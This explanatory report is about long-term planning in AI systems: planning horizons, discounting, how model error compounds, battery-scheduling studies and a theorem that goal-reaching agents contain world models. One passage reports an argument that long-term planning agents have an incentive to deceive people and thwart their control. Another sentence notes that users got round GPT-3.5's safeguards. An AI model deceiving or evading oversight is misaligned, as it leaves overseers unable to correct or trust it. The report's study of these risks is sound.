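# Long-term planning in AI systems: how it depends on forecasting and causal knowledge, and what it costs to remove

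## Planning, forecasting and causal knowledge: the basic ideas

Planning means choosing actions by comparing the futures they are likely to lead to. Chess programs, robots and software agents built on language models all do this to some degree, and some look much further ahead than others. A system can compare only the futures it can predict, and planning further ahead requires a longer chain of predictions.

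A planner lists actions it could take, predicts what each would lead to, assigns a value to each predicted outcome, and chooses the action whose predicted outcome is best. *Thoughts-as-Planning* (2026) closely follows these steps to edit a language model's written reasoning. Its program generates a batch of candidate edits, simulates a fixed number of steps onward from each, scores the final state of each simulation, and makes the edit with the highest score.

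Many planners replan as they act. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the engineering version, model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, checks the resulting state, and plans again. This lets it take later steps into account without committing to them.

Some systems act well without visibly planning. A chess-playing neural network, for example, may propose a move instantly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this implicit planning, which is carried out by learned behaviours. In explicit planning, the system considers different paths before it acts. Both kinds of planning can produce the same move.

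The predictions come from a world model, which here means anything in a system that can be used to predict the results of actions in its environment. Zhu's broader definition includes any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists properties that distinguish world models from other predictive models. A world model predicts the results of specific actions, such as turning left instead of right, and can be applied repeatedly to its own output to chain short predictions into long ones. It does not have to simulate the environment perfectly. A separate rule, called the policy, selects actions, so a system can have a good world model and a bad policy.

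A causal model must represent what would change if someone altered part of the world from outside, as well as what tends to occur together. Setting a variable by acting on it, rather than observing its value, is called an intervention. Every action a planner considers is an intervention.

### How far ahead a system looks

The planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, a system takes consequences into account when it chooses. A designer can set it in two ways, and *Human irrationality* (2021) uses both to model short-sighted people. One is a cut-off: rewards within the next h steps count equally and later ones count for nothing. The other is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which the planner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The total it tries to maximise is then

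G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward that follows the action at once, R₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the horizon. With a cut-off at h = 1, or with γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the system is myopic. Discounting also has a mathematical use that has nothing to do with impatience: as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it keeps the total finite in a task that never ends, provided that the rewards are bounded.

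A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually and never cuts them off, so converting it into a number of steps requires a convention. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses 1/(1−γ), which gives 2 steps for γ = 0.5 and 4 steps for γ = 0.75. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts the steps needed to cover all but a chosen small share of the total weight. For γ = 0.9, the first convention gives 10 steps and the second, with the share set at 1%, gives 44. Comparing horizons across papers therefore requires knowing which convention each one uses.

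### A choice between 3 now and 10 later

Suppose a system can choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 3 now. Action B gives nothing now, but three steps later it gives a reward of 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing.

A myopic chooser takes A because it counts only the immediate reward, and 3 is more than 0. A farsighted chooser that gives later rewards full weight (γ = 1) values B at 10p, so it takes B only if it believes that p is above 0.3. Discounting reduces the value of B to 10pγ³, so the chooser needs a higher estimate of p to take B. At γ = 0.9 the estimate has to exceed about 0.41, and once γ falls below about 0.67 the chooser takes A even if it is certain that B will produce its reward.

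The choice depends on the estimated p, and the pay-off depends on the true one. For the farsighted chooser with γ = 1, the averages come out like this:

| True p | Estimated p | Choice | Average pay-off | Gain over the myopic chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | B | 6 | +3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | B | 6 | +3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | B | 1 | −2 |

An estimate of p can be far from the true value without changing the choice, as long as both are on the same side of 0.3. If the estimate is below 0.3 and the true p is above it, the chooser loses the advantage of foresight but does no worse than a myopic chooser. Foresight does harm when the true p is below 0.3 and the estimate is above it.

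Real planners compare many more than two actions, which gives forecast errors more chances to change the choice. If there are ten versions of B, all truly worse than A, and the forecaster independently has a one-in-ten chance of overrating each one past the 0.3 mark, the chance that at least one looks better than A is about 65%. When that happens, the planner picks a worse action. Designers of learned world models run into this problem in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that planners which search over sampled actions can end up favouring those whose returns the model overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that planning amounts to a search for the learned model's errors, because it optimises inside that model. The plan that looks best in simulation may therefore be infeasible or unsafe outside it. So a model that is accurate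 on average can still be a poor guide to the action the planner chooses.

Foresight can also go wrong when every forecast is correct, since lengthening a short horizon a little can leave an agent worse off. Samiei and colleagues give two small examples close to A and B, with no uncertainty. In the "trap-jackpot fork", one branch pays 10 at once and the other pays a jackpot later. Discounted to the present, the jackpot is worth 5.12 at γ = 0.4, 12.50 at γ = 0.5 and 131.22 at γ = 0.9, so the agent switches to the jackpot as its horizon grows and stays with it. In the "hazard fork", one branch pays 10 at once, while the other pays nothing, then pays 50, then loses 50. The agent chooses the second branch only at middling discount factors, roughly from 0.28 to 0.72. A myopic agent gives the 50 little weight, and a very farsighted one gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows. The agent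 in between counts the gain but discounts away much of the loss, and ends up with a total of 0 where either of the others would have had 10.

The optimal planning horizon is the one that gives the best results with the model the planner has, and it may be shorter than the task.

### Three things that "long-term" can mean

"Long-term planning" can mean caring about distant outcomes, predicting them, or carrying out a long sequence of actions. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

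In this report, how much a system "cares" about distant outcomes means how much weight they carry in its choice. The word doesn't imply that the system feels anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses it in the same sense when it describes an agent with a finite horizon as not caring what happens after a given step. In the A-or-B example, γ represents how much the system cares.

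Predicting means estimating p. A weather model predicts days ahead but chooses nothing, so it has no planning horizon. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "predictor", which forecasts one step, from a "simulator", which chains steps together well enough to compare whole sequences of actions. According to the paper, a system can react quickly and competently with one-step predictions alone, but it needs a simulator when it has to weigh alternative futures before committing itself.

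*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, lists "long-term planning" among the marks of an agent and uses the term in the sense of carrying out a plan. The system reasons about how to approach a problem, constructs a plan and executes it step by step. This description does not refer to the distant future. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that the complexity of a goal matters more than the time it takes, and suggests the length of the required plan as a rough proxy for complexity. A related measure, goal depth, is the number of sub-goals a system must reach to meet a goal. How reliably the system carries out its actions also affects p. If B pays only when the system gets three actions right in a row, and it manages each with probability 0.8, then p is about 0.51 and B is the better choice. At 0.6 per action, p drops to about 0.22 and the system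 should take the 3.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different meanings of long-term planning. Theory about imperfect models and proposals to build myopic systems vary how much distant outcomes count. Records of forecasting accuracy, and experiments on whether a system can tell causes from correlations, test only prediction. Theorems about carrying out plans assume an agent that reaches distant goals and derive what it must be able to predict. Experiments on language models that reason at length test whether predictions of later steps affect the choice of the present one. The evaluation organisation METR measures carrying out with its task-completion time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given probability. This is not a planning horizon, because an agent might complete a day-long task by doing whatever looks best at each moment.

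### Ability and tendency

A system's capabilities are the things it can do when someone sets it to do them, and its propensities are which of those things it tends to do. In *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, Riche, Raldua Veuthey and Gietz (2024) contrast what a model "can do" with what it "prioritizes", and insist that calling something a propensity describes behaviour without making any claim about motives. In an example they quote from the evaluation group Apollo Research, the language model GPT-3.5 was capable of producing harmful content, as users who got round its safeguards showed, but it usually refused requests for it.

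Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more of a capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious chooser and a reckless one both miss the best option. The tendency to plan ahead also seems to be something a system can have too little or too much of. A system with too little gives up B when B is worth 6, and one with too much acts on forecasts that are too unreliable to trust.

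Ability and propensity are also unusually hard to distinguish in planning. A system that chooses A may give the future no weight, which is a matter of propensity, or it may have underestimated p or failed to work out that B brings any reward, which are failures of ability. A system that chooses B may have compared futures, or it may choose B out of habit because training often rewarded it. Being able to plan is necessary for having the propensity to plan but doesn't prove it, so measuring the propensity requires separate methods.

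### Two claims

One claim is that long-term planning requires forecasting and causal knowledge, because a system can plan far ahead only as well as it can predict what its own actions would change. The A-or-B example makes this nearly obvious for explicit planners, since planning over a long horizon without a usable estimate of p is gambling. The claim is harder to assess for systems that never consult a model. Zhu describes a large family of these, model-free reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward and build no explicit model of their environment. The agents that Samiei and colleagues trained were of this kind, and the best of them on one task had an effective horizon of 128 steps. Such an agent has in a sense stored the answers to forecasting questions without working them out, and it can rely on them only while the world keeps behaving as it did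 in training. The claim depends on whether an agent that can handle many new distant goals must contain a world model in some form.

The other claim is that usefulness rises with the planning horizon, so removing long-term planning makes a system less useful. *CASSANDRA* (2026) reports a simple example from a simulated business in which the planner can hire staff. A planner that looked one action ahead missed the benefit of hiring, but looking two actions ahead was enough to capture it if the planner had a perfect model of the business. In experiments by Samiei and colleagues, agents gathering 40 items scattered over a grid did best with effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps, and the best horizon was longer when the items lay further apart. When a large reward would vanish after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. The benefit of a longer horizon therefore levels off or reverses at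 a point that depends on the task, so the defensible claim is that a system does worse when its horizon is shorter than its task requires. How much worse it does on the work people want from AI systems is a disputed empirical question.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that long-term planning agents (systems designed to prefer the plans they expect to serve a goal best over a long period) have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. Such planning depends on forecasting and causal knowledge, so people concerned with AI safety can check a system for that knowledge as one way to look for the ability before it does damage. The paper also proposes forbidding developers to build these agents once they are sufficiently capable. A ban is harder to agree on and to keep when the forbidden systems are more useful, so it also matters how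 much usefulness is lost by removing long-term planning.

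## How far ahead it pays to plan with an imperfect model

When a planner's model is inaccurate, the best planning horizon can be shorter than the task, because looking further ahead gives the planner more chances to mistake noise in its data for a good plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave this explanation and tested it in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Engineers already used short horizons to save computing time, but they expected worse decisions as a result.

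### Planning loss

The world in the analysis has fixed lists of states and actions. Each action brings a reward between 0 and some maximum R, and moves the agent to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The agent does not know these probabilities. It has n observations of what followed each action in each state, uses the observed frequencies as its model, and computes the policy that would be best if the model were exactly right, ignoring the model's uncertainty.

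The problem fixes one discount factor, γ₀, which sets how much delayed rewards count in scoring the agent's results. The designer picks a second, γ, anywhere from 0 to γ₀, which the planner uses to compute its policy. The planning loss is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the planner's policy, when both run in the real world and are scored with γ₀. If this gap depends on the starting state, the planning loss is the largest gap. Because the scoring always uses γ₀, a planner with a low γ that has a smaller planning loss than one with a higher γ has come closer to the best long-run result.

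### Why a longer horizon leaves more room for error

Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has to estimate only where actions lead. At γ = 0 it picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Wrong estimates cannot affect that choice, so, ties aside, the planner can produce only one policy. At a higher γ the policy depends on the estimates. Jiang and colleagues proved that the set of policies that some estimate could make optimal never loses a member as γ rises. If the best available reward differs between states, then at a high enough γ the set contains a large share of all possible policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

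For almost any policy, however silly, we can imagine a world in which following it leads permanently to the best state and departing from it leads permanently to a worse one. A patient enough planner in that world would follow the policy, because a permanent difference outweighs any single reward. A small data set can by chance resemble such a world, and a farsighted planner will then adopt the silly policy. Statisticians call this overfitting, because a method flexible enough to fit almost anything will also fit the chance patterns in its data.

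The paper's bound on planning loss holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

planning loss ≤ R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2KN/δ) / (2n) )

Here K is the number of combinations of a state and an action, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The bound is easier to read in steps. With H = 1/(1 − γ) for the planner's horizon and H₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀) for the horizon of the scoring, it becomes

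planning loss ≤ R(H₀ − H) + 2RH² × √( ln(2KN/δ) / (2n) )

The first term is the loss from not planning far enough ahead, and it shrinks to zero as H approaches H₀. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model, and it grows with H and shrinks as the data accumulate. H is squared in the second term because a longer horizon makes the totals that the planner has to estimate larger, and because the model's error at each step adds up over more steps.

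The table shows how the terms trade off when R = 1, H₀ = 100, δ = 0.05, and there are 10 states and 2 actions. For simplicity, N is fixed at its maximum of 1,024.

| Horizon H | γ | First term | Second term, n = 10,000 | Sum | Second term, n = 1,000,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 0.02 | 98.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 80 | 20.9 | 100.9 | 2.1 | 82.1 |
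| 50 | 0.98 | 50 | 130.5 | 180.5 | 13.0 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 521.8 | 521.8 | 52.2 | 52.2 |

With 10,000 observations of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 10 steps. With a hundred times as much data, it is lowest at about 96 steps. In this simplified version, the horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of the amount of data.

As a guarantee, the bound is close to worthless. Even after 10,000 observations of everything, it only ensures that the loss stays below 95, and the loss in this example can never exceed 100. The number of policies, N, also matters less than the explanation suggests. Because N is inside a logarithm, raising it from 1 to 1,024 increases the second term by only about 43%, whereas lengthening H from 1 to 100 multiplies the term by 10,000. The term grows mainly because error accumulates over steps. The bound therefore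 supports the qualitative claim that some middle horizon should do best, and that this horizon should lengthen as the data improve. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens with realistic amounts of data.

### Tests on random worlds

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead from a given state to five possible next states, with randomly chosen probabilities. They scored results with γ₀ = 0.99. An agent took random actions for 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps each, which gave it an average of 2.5 to 25 observations of each action in each state. For each world and amount of data, they drew 1,000 data sets, planned with 11 values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and measured how much each policy lost.

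In the plotted example world, the loss fell as γ rose from 0, reached a minimum well before 0.99, and then climbed again. Averaged over all the worlds, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs. A γ of 0.65 gives a horizon of less than three steps, while the policies were scored over a horizon of about 100. The best γ also tended to rise with data within nearly every individual world. In a companion test, the same policies kept improving as γ rose when they were scored inside the estimated model, so a designer who checked plans only against the model that produced them would have chosen the longest horizon every time.

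The best horizons were probably so short partly because of the worlds tested. When an action scatters the agent at random over half of all states, it has little influence on what happens ten steps later, so planning far ahead helps little. In a maze whose only reward is 30 steps away, a three-step horizon would do very badly. The best horizon also grew with the amount of data, a result that depends less on this feature of the worlds and that appeared in a very different test too.

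The planner in that test had an accurate simulator and was limited only in how much it could search. The task was RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a robot decides which rocks to collect without knowing for certain which are valuable. The planner used a method called UCT, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulating them from the current state. Jiang and colleagues gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision and varied the maximum length of a run up to about 20 steps, while episodes typically lasted hundreds. An intermediate length scored best each time, and the best length was greater when the planner had more runs. A tree built from few samples is itself an inaccurate model of the future, even when every sample comes from an accurate simulator.

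A designer rarely knows the best horizon in advance. Jiang and colleagues tried to find it by cross-validation. They estimated one model from part of the data, planned with it at several values of γ, and scored the plans in a second model estimated from the rest. Over 10,000 random worlds, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data, while no single fixed γ did well at every amount. One known flaw is that a model estimated from a small held-out set contains less randomness than the real world, which can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

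### How errors compound

The chance that every prediction in a chain is right falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the first 10 are all right about 35% of the time and the first 20 about 12%. The chance that all are right drops below half at the seventh step. With 95% accuracy per step, it drops below half at the 14th step, and with 99% accuracy, at the 69th. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of steps for which the chain can be trusted.

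Real errors are not independent. An early mistake may not affect anything the planner cares about, in which case the arithmetic overstates the harm. The arithmetic can also understate it, because a model that simulates many steps takes its own output as its next input. After one bad prediction, it has to predict from a state that may never occur and that its training data did not cover. *HaM-World* (2026), a paper on a world model for controlling simulated bodies, describes two ways this goes wrong. The predicted states can become so similar that different plans appear to lead to the same outcome. They can also drift outside the range of the training data, where the model's reward estimates are unreliable. In either case, the planner can no longer tell good plans from bad ones.

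In the paper's direct measurements on a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, the model's squared prediction error grew from 0.72 after 3 steps to 2.53 after 7 and 11.55 after 20. The error grew sixteenfold while the number of steps grew less than sevenfold.

### Horizon tests with a learned model

*HaM-World* then tested how this affects planning. The system learned its model from 100,000 steps of experience on each task. To choose an action, it samples 128 action sequences, simulates each, samples again around the best 16, and repeats this six times. It replans after every action. During training, it simulated 6 steps ahead. The experimenters later changed that number but not the model.

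| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score | Score at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Running (a model cheetah) | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 | −85.8% |

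The best planning length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, three of the four scores had fallen below their starting point, one of them close to zero, and each decision took three to five times as long.

Model error is probably not the only cause. The planner still sampled 128 sequences at a time when each sequence was more than three times as long, so it searched the possibilities more thinly, much as UCT did with few runs. The system had also trained with 6-step planning throughout, which may have tuned it to that length. At every setting, the planner adds a learned estimate of all the reward still to come after the last simulated step, so it takes distant consequences into account without simulating them. The table therefore shows how many steps are worth simulating before relying on a rougher estimate, not how much weight to give the distant future.

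A planner can also tolerate considerable error in its model if the error doesn't change how the options rank. In another test, *HaM-World* compared its own model with TD-MPC2 on the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. Its model ranked the best plan first in 33% of cases, and TD-MPC2 did so in 15%. Although both figures are low, both systems control their simulated bodies far better than chance, because the second- or third-best plan often works nearly as well.

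### Accuracy at one step and success over many

Developers often compare world models by how well they predict the next step, but Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a case where this comparison was not a fair guide to planning. It would be a fair guide if errors compounded at a constant rate, because a model that was better at one step would then be better at twenty. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel, which learns a world model from images, and tested it on TwoRoom, a task in which a dot has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door.

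Singh compared three trained versions: his early attempt, which had data-handling mistakes, the original developers' release, and his corrected version. The error column gives each model's one-step error relative to assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better. Near and far goals are positions recorded 25 and 100 frames later in a stored run.

| Version | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
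|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

On near goals, more accurate models succeeded more often, although with 50 trials per condition the differences could be chance. On far goals, the least accurate model, an early attempt, did best by a margin too large for chance. The two more accurate models overshot. With 50 steps allowed, they finished on average 117 and 123 units from the goal in an arena about 192 units across, while random movement finished at 111 and the least accurate model at 41. Extra time helped the least accurate model a great deal and the others hardly at all.

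The experiment does not establish that accuracy harms long-range planning. It compared only three models, each trained once, and the two that overshot took three past frames as input while the early attempt took one, which alone might explain the result. Singh suggests that an accurate model makes the planner commit to extreme movements, but did not test the idea. The experiment also varied the distance of the goal but kept the planner's horizon fixed, so it does not show which horizon would have been best. It does show that low one-step error does not guarantee success at more distant goals. Reliable success at those goals may well require an accurate model, as a theorem about goal-reaching agents holds, but the model has to be accurate over the whole route.

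The *HaM-World* measurements support the same conclusion. On the finger task, its model's error was about a fifth of TD-MPC2's after 3 steps (0.72 against 3.48) but about three times as large after 20 (11.55 against 3.90). Each error is in that model's own internal coordinates, so the levels are hard to compare, but the HaM-World model's error grew sixteenfold between 3 and 20 steps, while TD-MPC2's grew by 12%. Someone choosing a model for long plans would need to test the candidates at that length.

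### What replanning can and cannot repair

Replanning after every action, as in model predictive control, stops the model's prediction errors from accumulating from one action to the next, because each new plan starts from the state the system has actually reached. This is why *HaM-World* can control a body for hundreds of steps with a model whose predictions are useful for perhaps a dozen.

Replanning is only a partial remedy because each new plan comes from the same model. At 90% accuracy per step, a new 20-step forecast is right throughout only 12% of the time. Errors in the later steps can make a bad first action look good, and the planner may repeat the mistake each time it replans. The finger-spinning system lost 86% of its score when planning 20 steps ahead, even though it replanned after every action. Jiang and colleagues' agents also did worse with long horizons, although they observed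 their true state before each choice.

Replanning also assumes that the planner can observe its current state. If its view is incomplete, it has to guess the starting point of every forecast, so its errors begin before it predicts the first step. *HaM-World* reports that the score on the finger task fell from 254 to 74 when the effect of each action was delayed by two steps, and to 92 when a random 30% of the observation was hidden at each step. A version trained with no memory of past observations scored 34 on the task without either change.

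Some actions cannot be undone, so a later correction comes too late. Frequent replanning may also take too much computation. Singh's planner follows the original design and carries out its entire plan before making another, so it has few chances to detect an overshoot.

### Foresight counted in money

In battery scheduling, the value of looking ahead can be measured in money. The owner of a large battery buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. A scheduler that looks one hour ahead will miss the evening peak, while one that looks two days ahead will rely on prices that nobody can forecast well. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) varied the planning horizon, the forecast error and the type of battery together. They used artificial price series, some modelled on two Estonian electricity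 markets.

In the simulations, a new price forecast arrives every three hours. The scheduler finds the most profitable plan over its horizon as if the forecast were certain, carries out the first three hours, and plans again. Its earnings depend on the actual prices. Forecast errors grow further into the future, and an "uncertainty factor" scales them. A factor of 1 roughly matches real forecasts for the day-ahead market, where traders buy and sell power for the following day, while a factor of 10 matches the much less predictable market that grid operators use to correct imbalances at short notice.

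The paper defines the "effective planning horizon" as the shortest horizon that yields practically the maximum profit with perfect price forecasts. Information about later prices adds practically no profit because the battery will have filled and emptied before those prices matter. The term is unrelated to the discount-based horizon 1/(1 − γ). Forecast errors can make the optimal planning horizon shorter than the effective one, and the paper calls the difference the uncertainty gap.

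Profit levels off early for fast batteries. One that can charge fully in an hour typically gained nothing from looking more than 5 to 8 hours ahead. For a four-hour battery the figure was 16 to 24 hours, and for a six-hour battery it ran from 20 to 36 hours, the longest horizon in the study, and sometimes beyond. Worse forecasts then shortened the horizon that paid best. These are the optimal horizons, in hours, for the most realistic of the day-ahead price series:

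| Time to charge fully | Factor 0.1 (nearly perfect) | Factor 1 | Factor 3 | Factor 6 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 26 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 28 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Batteries that fill slowly benefit from planning more than a day ahead if forecasts are nearly perfect. When forecasts are poor, every battery does best by planning about 4 to 6 hours ahead, even one that takes 24 hours to fill, because the forecasts beyond that are too inaccurate to help.

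The exact best horizons are less reliable than the trend, because profit is often nearly flat around its peak. In one example, a horizon of 9 or 10 hours earned almost as much as the nominal best of 15. Planning past the optimum therefore often loses little profit. When forecast errors were the size of those in real day-ahead forecasts, fast batteries generally lost little or nothing by looking too far ahead. With errors three times as large, two examples with fairly fast batteries lost 4.2% and 6.3%, an estimated several thousand euros a month for a 50-megawatt-hour installation. The losses could be much larger where prices moved little. On a calmer version of the day-ahead price series, a four-hour battery did best with an 11-hour horizon, and the worst of the longer horizons earned 30% less, with errors no greater than those of real day-ahead forecasts.

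Forecast errors cost more when prices are calm, because price rises then barely cover the charges on a trade. In the simulation, a battery that buys at a market price of €50 pays about €60 after charges, so the price has to rise by a fifth before a sale earns anything. A moderate forecast error turns many good trades into bad ones when prices barely clear that threshold, but good trades stay profitable when prices swing widely. Replacing nearly perfect forecasts with day-ahead-quality ones cut the best revenue of a one-hour battery from about €63 to €58 a day per megawatt-hour on the lively series, and from about €20 to €12 on the calm one.

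The scheduler's design may exaggerate how far ahead it needs to plan. The scheduler gives no value to energy left in the battery at the end of its horizon, so with a short horizon it gains nothing by storing power for later. *HaM-World*'s planner avoids this problem by adding an estimate of rewards beyond its horizon. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that schedulers could learn how much charge to leave at the end, or give distant hours less weight instead of cutting them off.

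When future prices are known, a longer horizon does no harm. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, asked how far ahead an energy storage scheduler must look in that case to be sure of making the best decisions for the next 24 hours, whatever the prices beyond the horizon. Their test solves the problem twice, once requiring the storage to end as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both versions have an optimal solution with the same amount of energy stored after 24 hours, nothing beyond the horizon can change those decisions, and every longer horizon also passes the test. For some price patterns, no horizon passes.

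Using Danish prices from late 2024, Prat and colleagues found that storage needing 9 to 12 hours to fill or empty often required more than 48 hours of known prices. Storage five times slower always required well over 48 hours, and the longest requirement in the study was 410 hours, or about 17 days. The study's standard is stricter than nearly maximal profit, which partly explains why its figures are so much higher than those for the Estonian-style series. Electricity prices depend partly on the weather, a chaotic system that nobody can forecast in detail 17 days ahead.

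## What agents that reach distant goals must know about their environment

Jiang and colleagues started with an inaccurate model and looked for the planning horizon that suited it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) started instead with an agent that succeeds at goals with many steps. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to its actions. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so it also applies to model-free learners.

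Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim in 1970. Their well-known good regulator theorem holds that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count that rule as a model, even if it assigns the same action to every state and so contains no information about the effects of actions.

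### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment, like the one Jiang and colleagues analysed, has fixed lists of states and actions, but it has no rewards or discount factor. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The world model in the theorem is an approximate list of all these transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees the current state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

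A sub-goal is a state or action that the agent must bring about now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals in a fixed order, or a set of alternative sequences. Its goal depth, n, is the length of the longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer.

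The failure rate, d, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 40% of the time, a robot with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 36% of the time. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate even in a very unpredictable world, because it has to get the odds right but doesn't have to know how each attempt will turn out.

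### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 applies to deterministic agents, which always make the same choice in the same circumstances. For any n above 1, a fixed procedure can estimate every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the largest possible error is:

| Goal depth n | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
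|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

If the true probability is 0.5, the guarantee is empty at n = 2 sub-goals, because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value. At n = 201 and a failure rate of d = 0.1, the agent's choices narrow the estimate to between about 0.45 and 0.55. More sub-goals can make up for a higher failure rate, but an agent with d = 0.9 needs about nine times as many as one with d = 0.1 to give the same guarantee.

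The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 201 and d = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. The agent may meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. That mistake would matter over a much longer plan, since an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 steps.

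The theorem also limits what an agent with poor knowledge can achieve. If an agent's choices imply a probability of 0.7 where the true value is 0.5, it must fall more than 10% short of the best possible performance on at least one goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. When learning such a model is impossible, there is no guarantee that the agent will succeed at new long tasks.

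### How the agent's choices reveal the probabilities

Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens 30% of the time when the robot pushes it. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
- press the green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

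The robot's first action commits it to one of these. It can take any amount of time to get back into position between pushes. It cannot affect how often the door opens, so its best option is to press the button for the more likely result.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Green |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
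| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

An optimal robot switches from green to red at k = 3. This is close to the average number of openings in ten attempts, so dividing 3 by ten gives an estimate of 0.3 for the chance of an opening on each attempt. The experimenter only has to see which button the robot would press for each k, and doesn't need to have it carry out the task.

A robot with failure rate d may press the wrong button if the two chances are close enough. At d = 0.1, none of the pairs in the table is that close, so the robot still switches at k = 3. At d = 0.5, it could press either button at k = 2 and at k = 3. The switch may then come at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives estimates from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts narrow this range, because the share of pushes that open the door varies less in a longer series.

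Each attempt has two sub-goals: reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result. Pressing the button adds one more, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Ten attempts give a depth of 21, and the depth of 201 in the earlier table comes from 100 attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

An agent "contains" a world model in this sense if one can work out the probabilities from its choices. A giant lookup table listing the right first action for every goal would qualify, even though it would not predict anything when choosing.

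### Why a myopic agent can do without this knowledge

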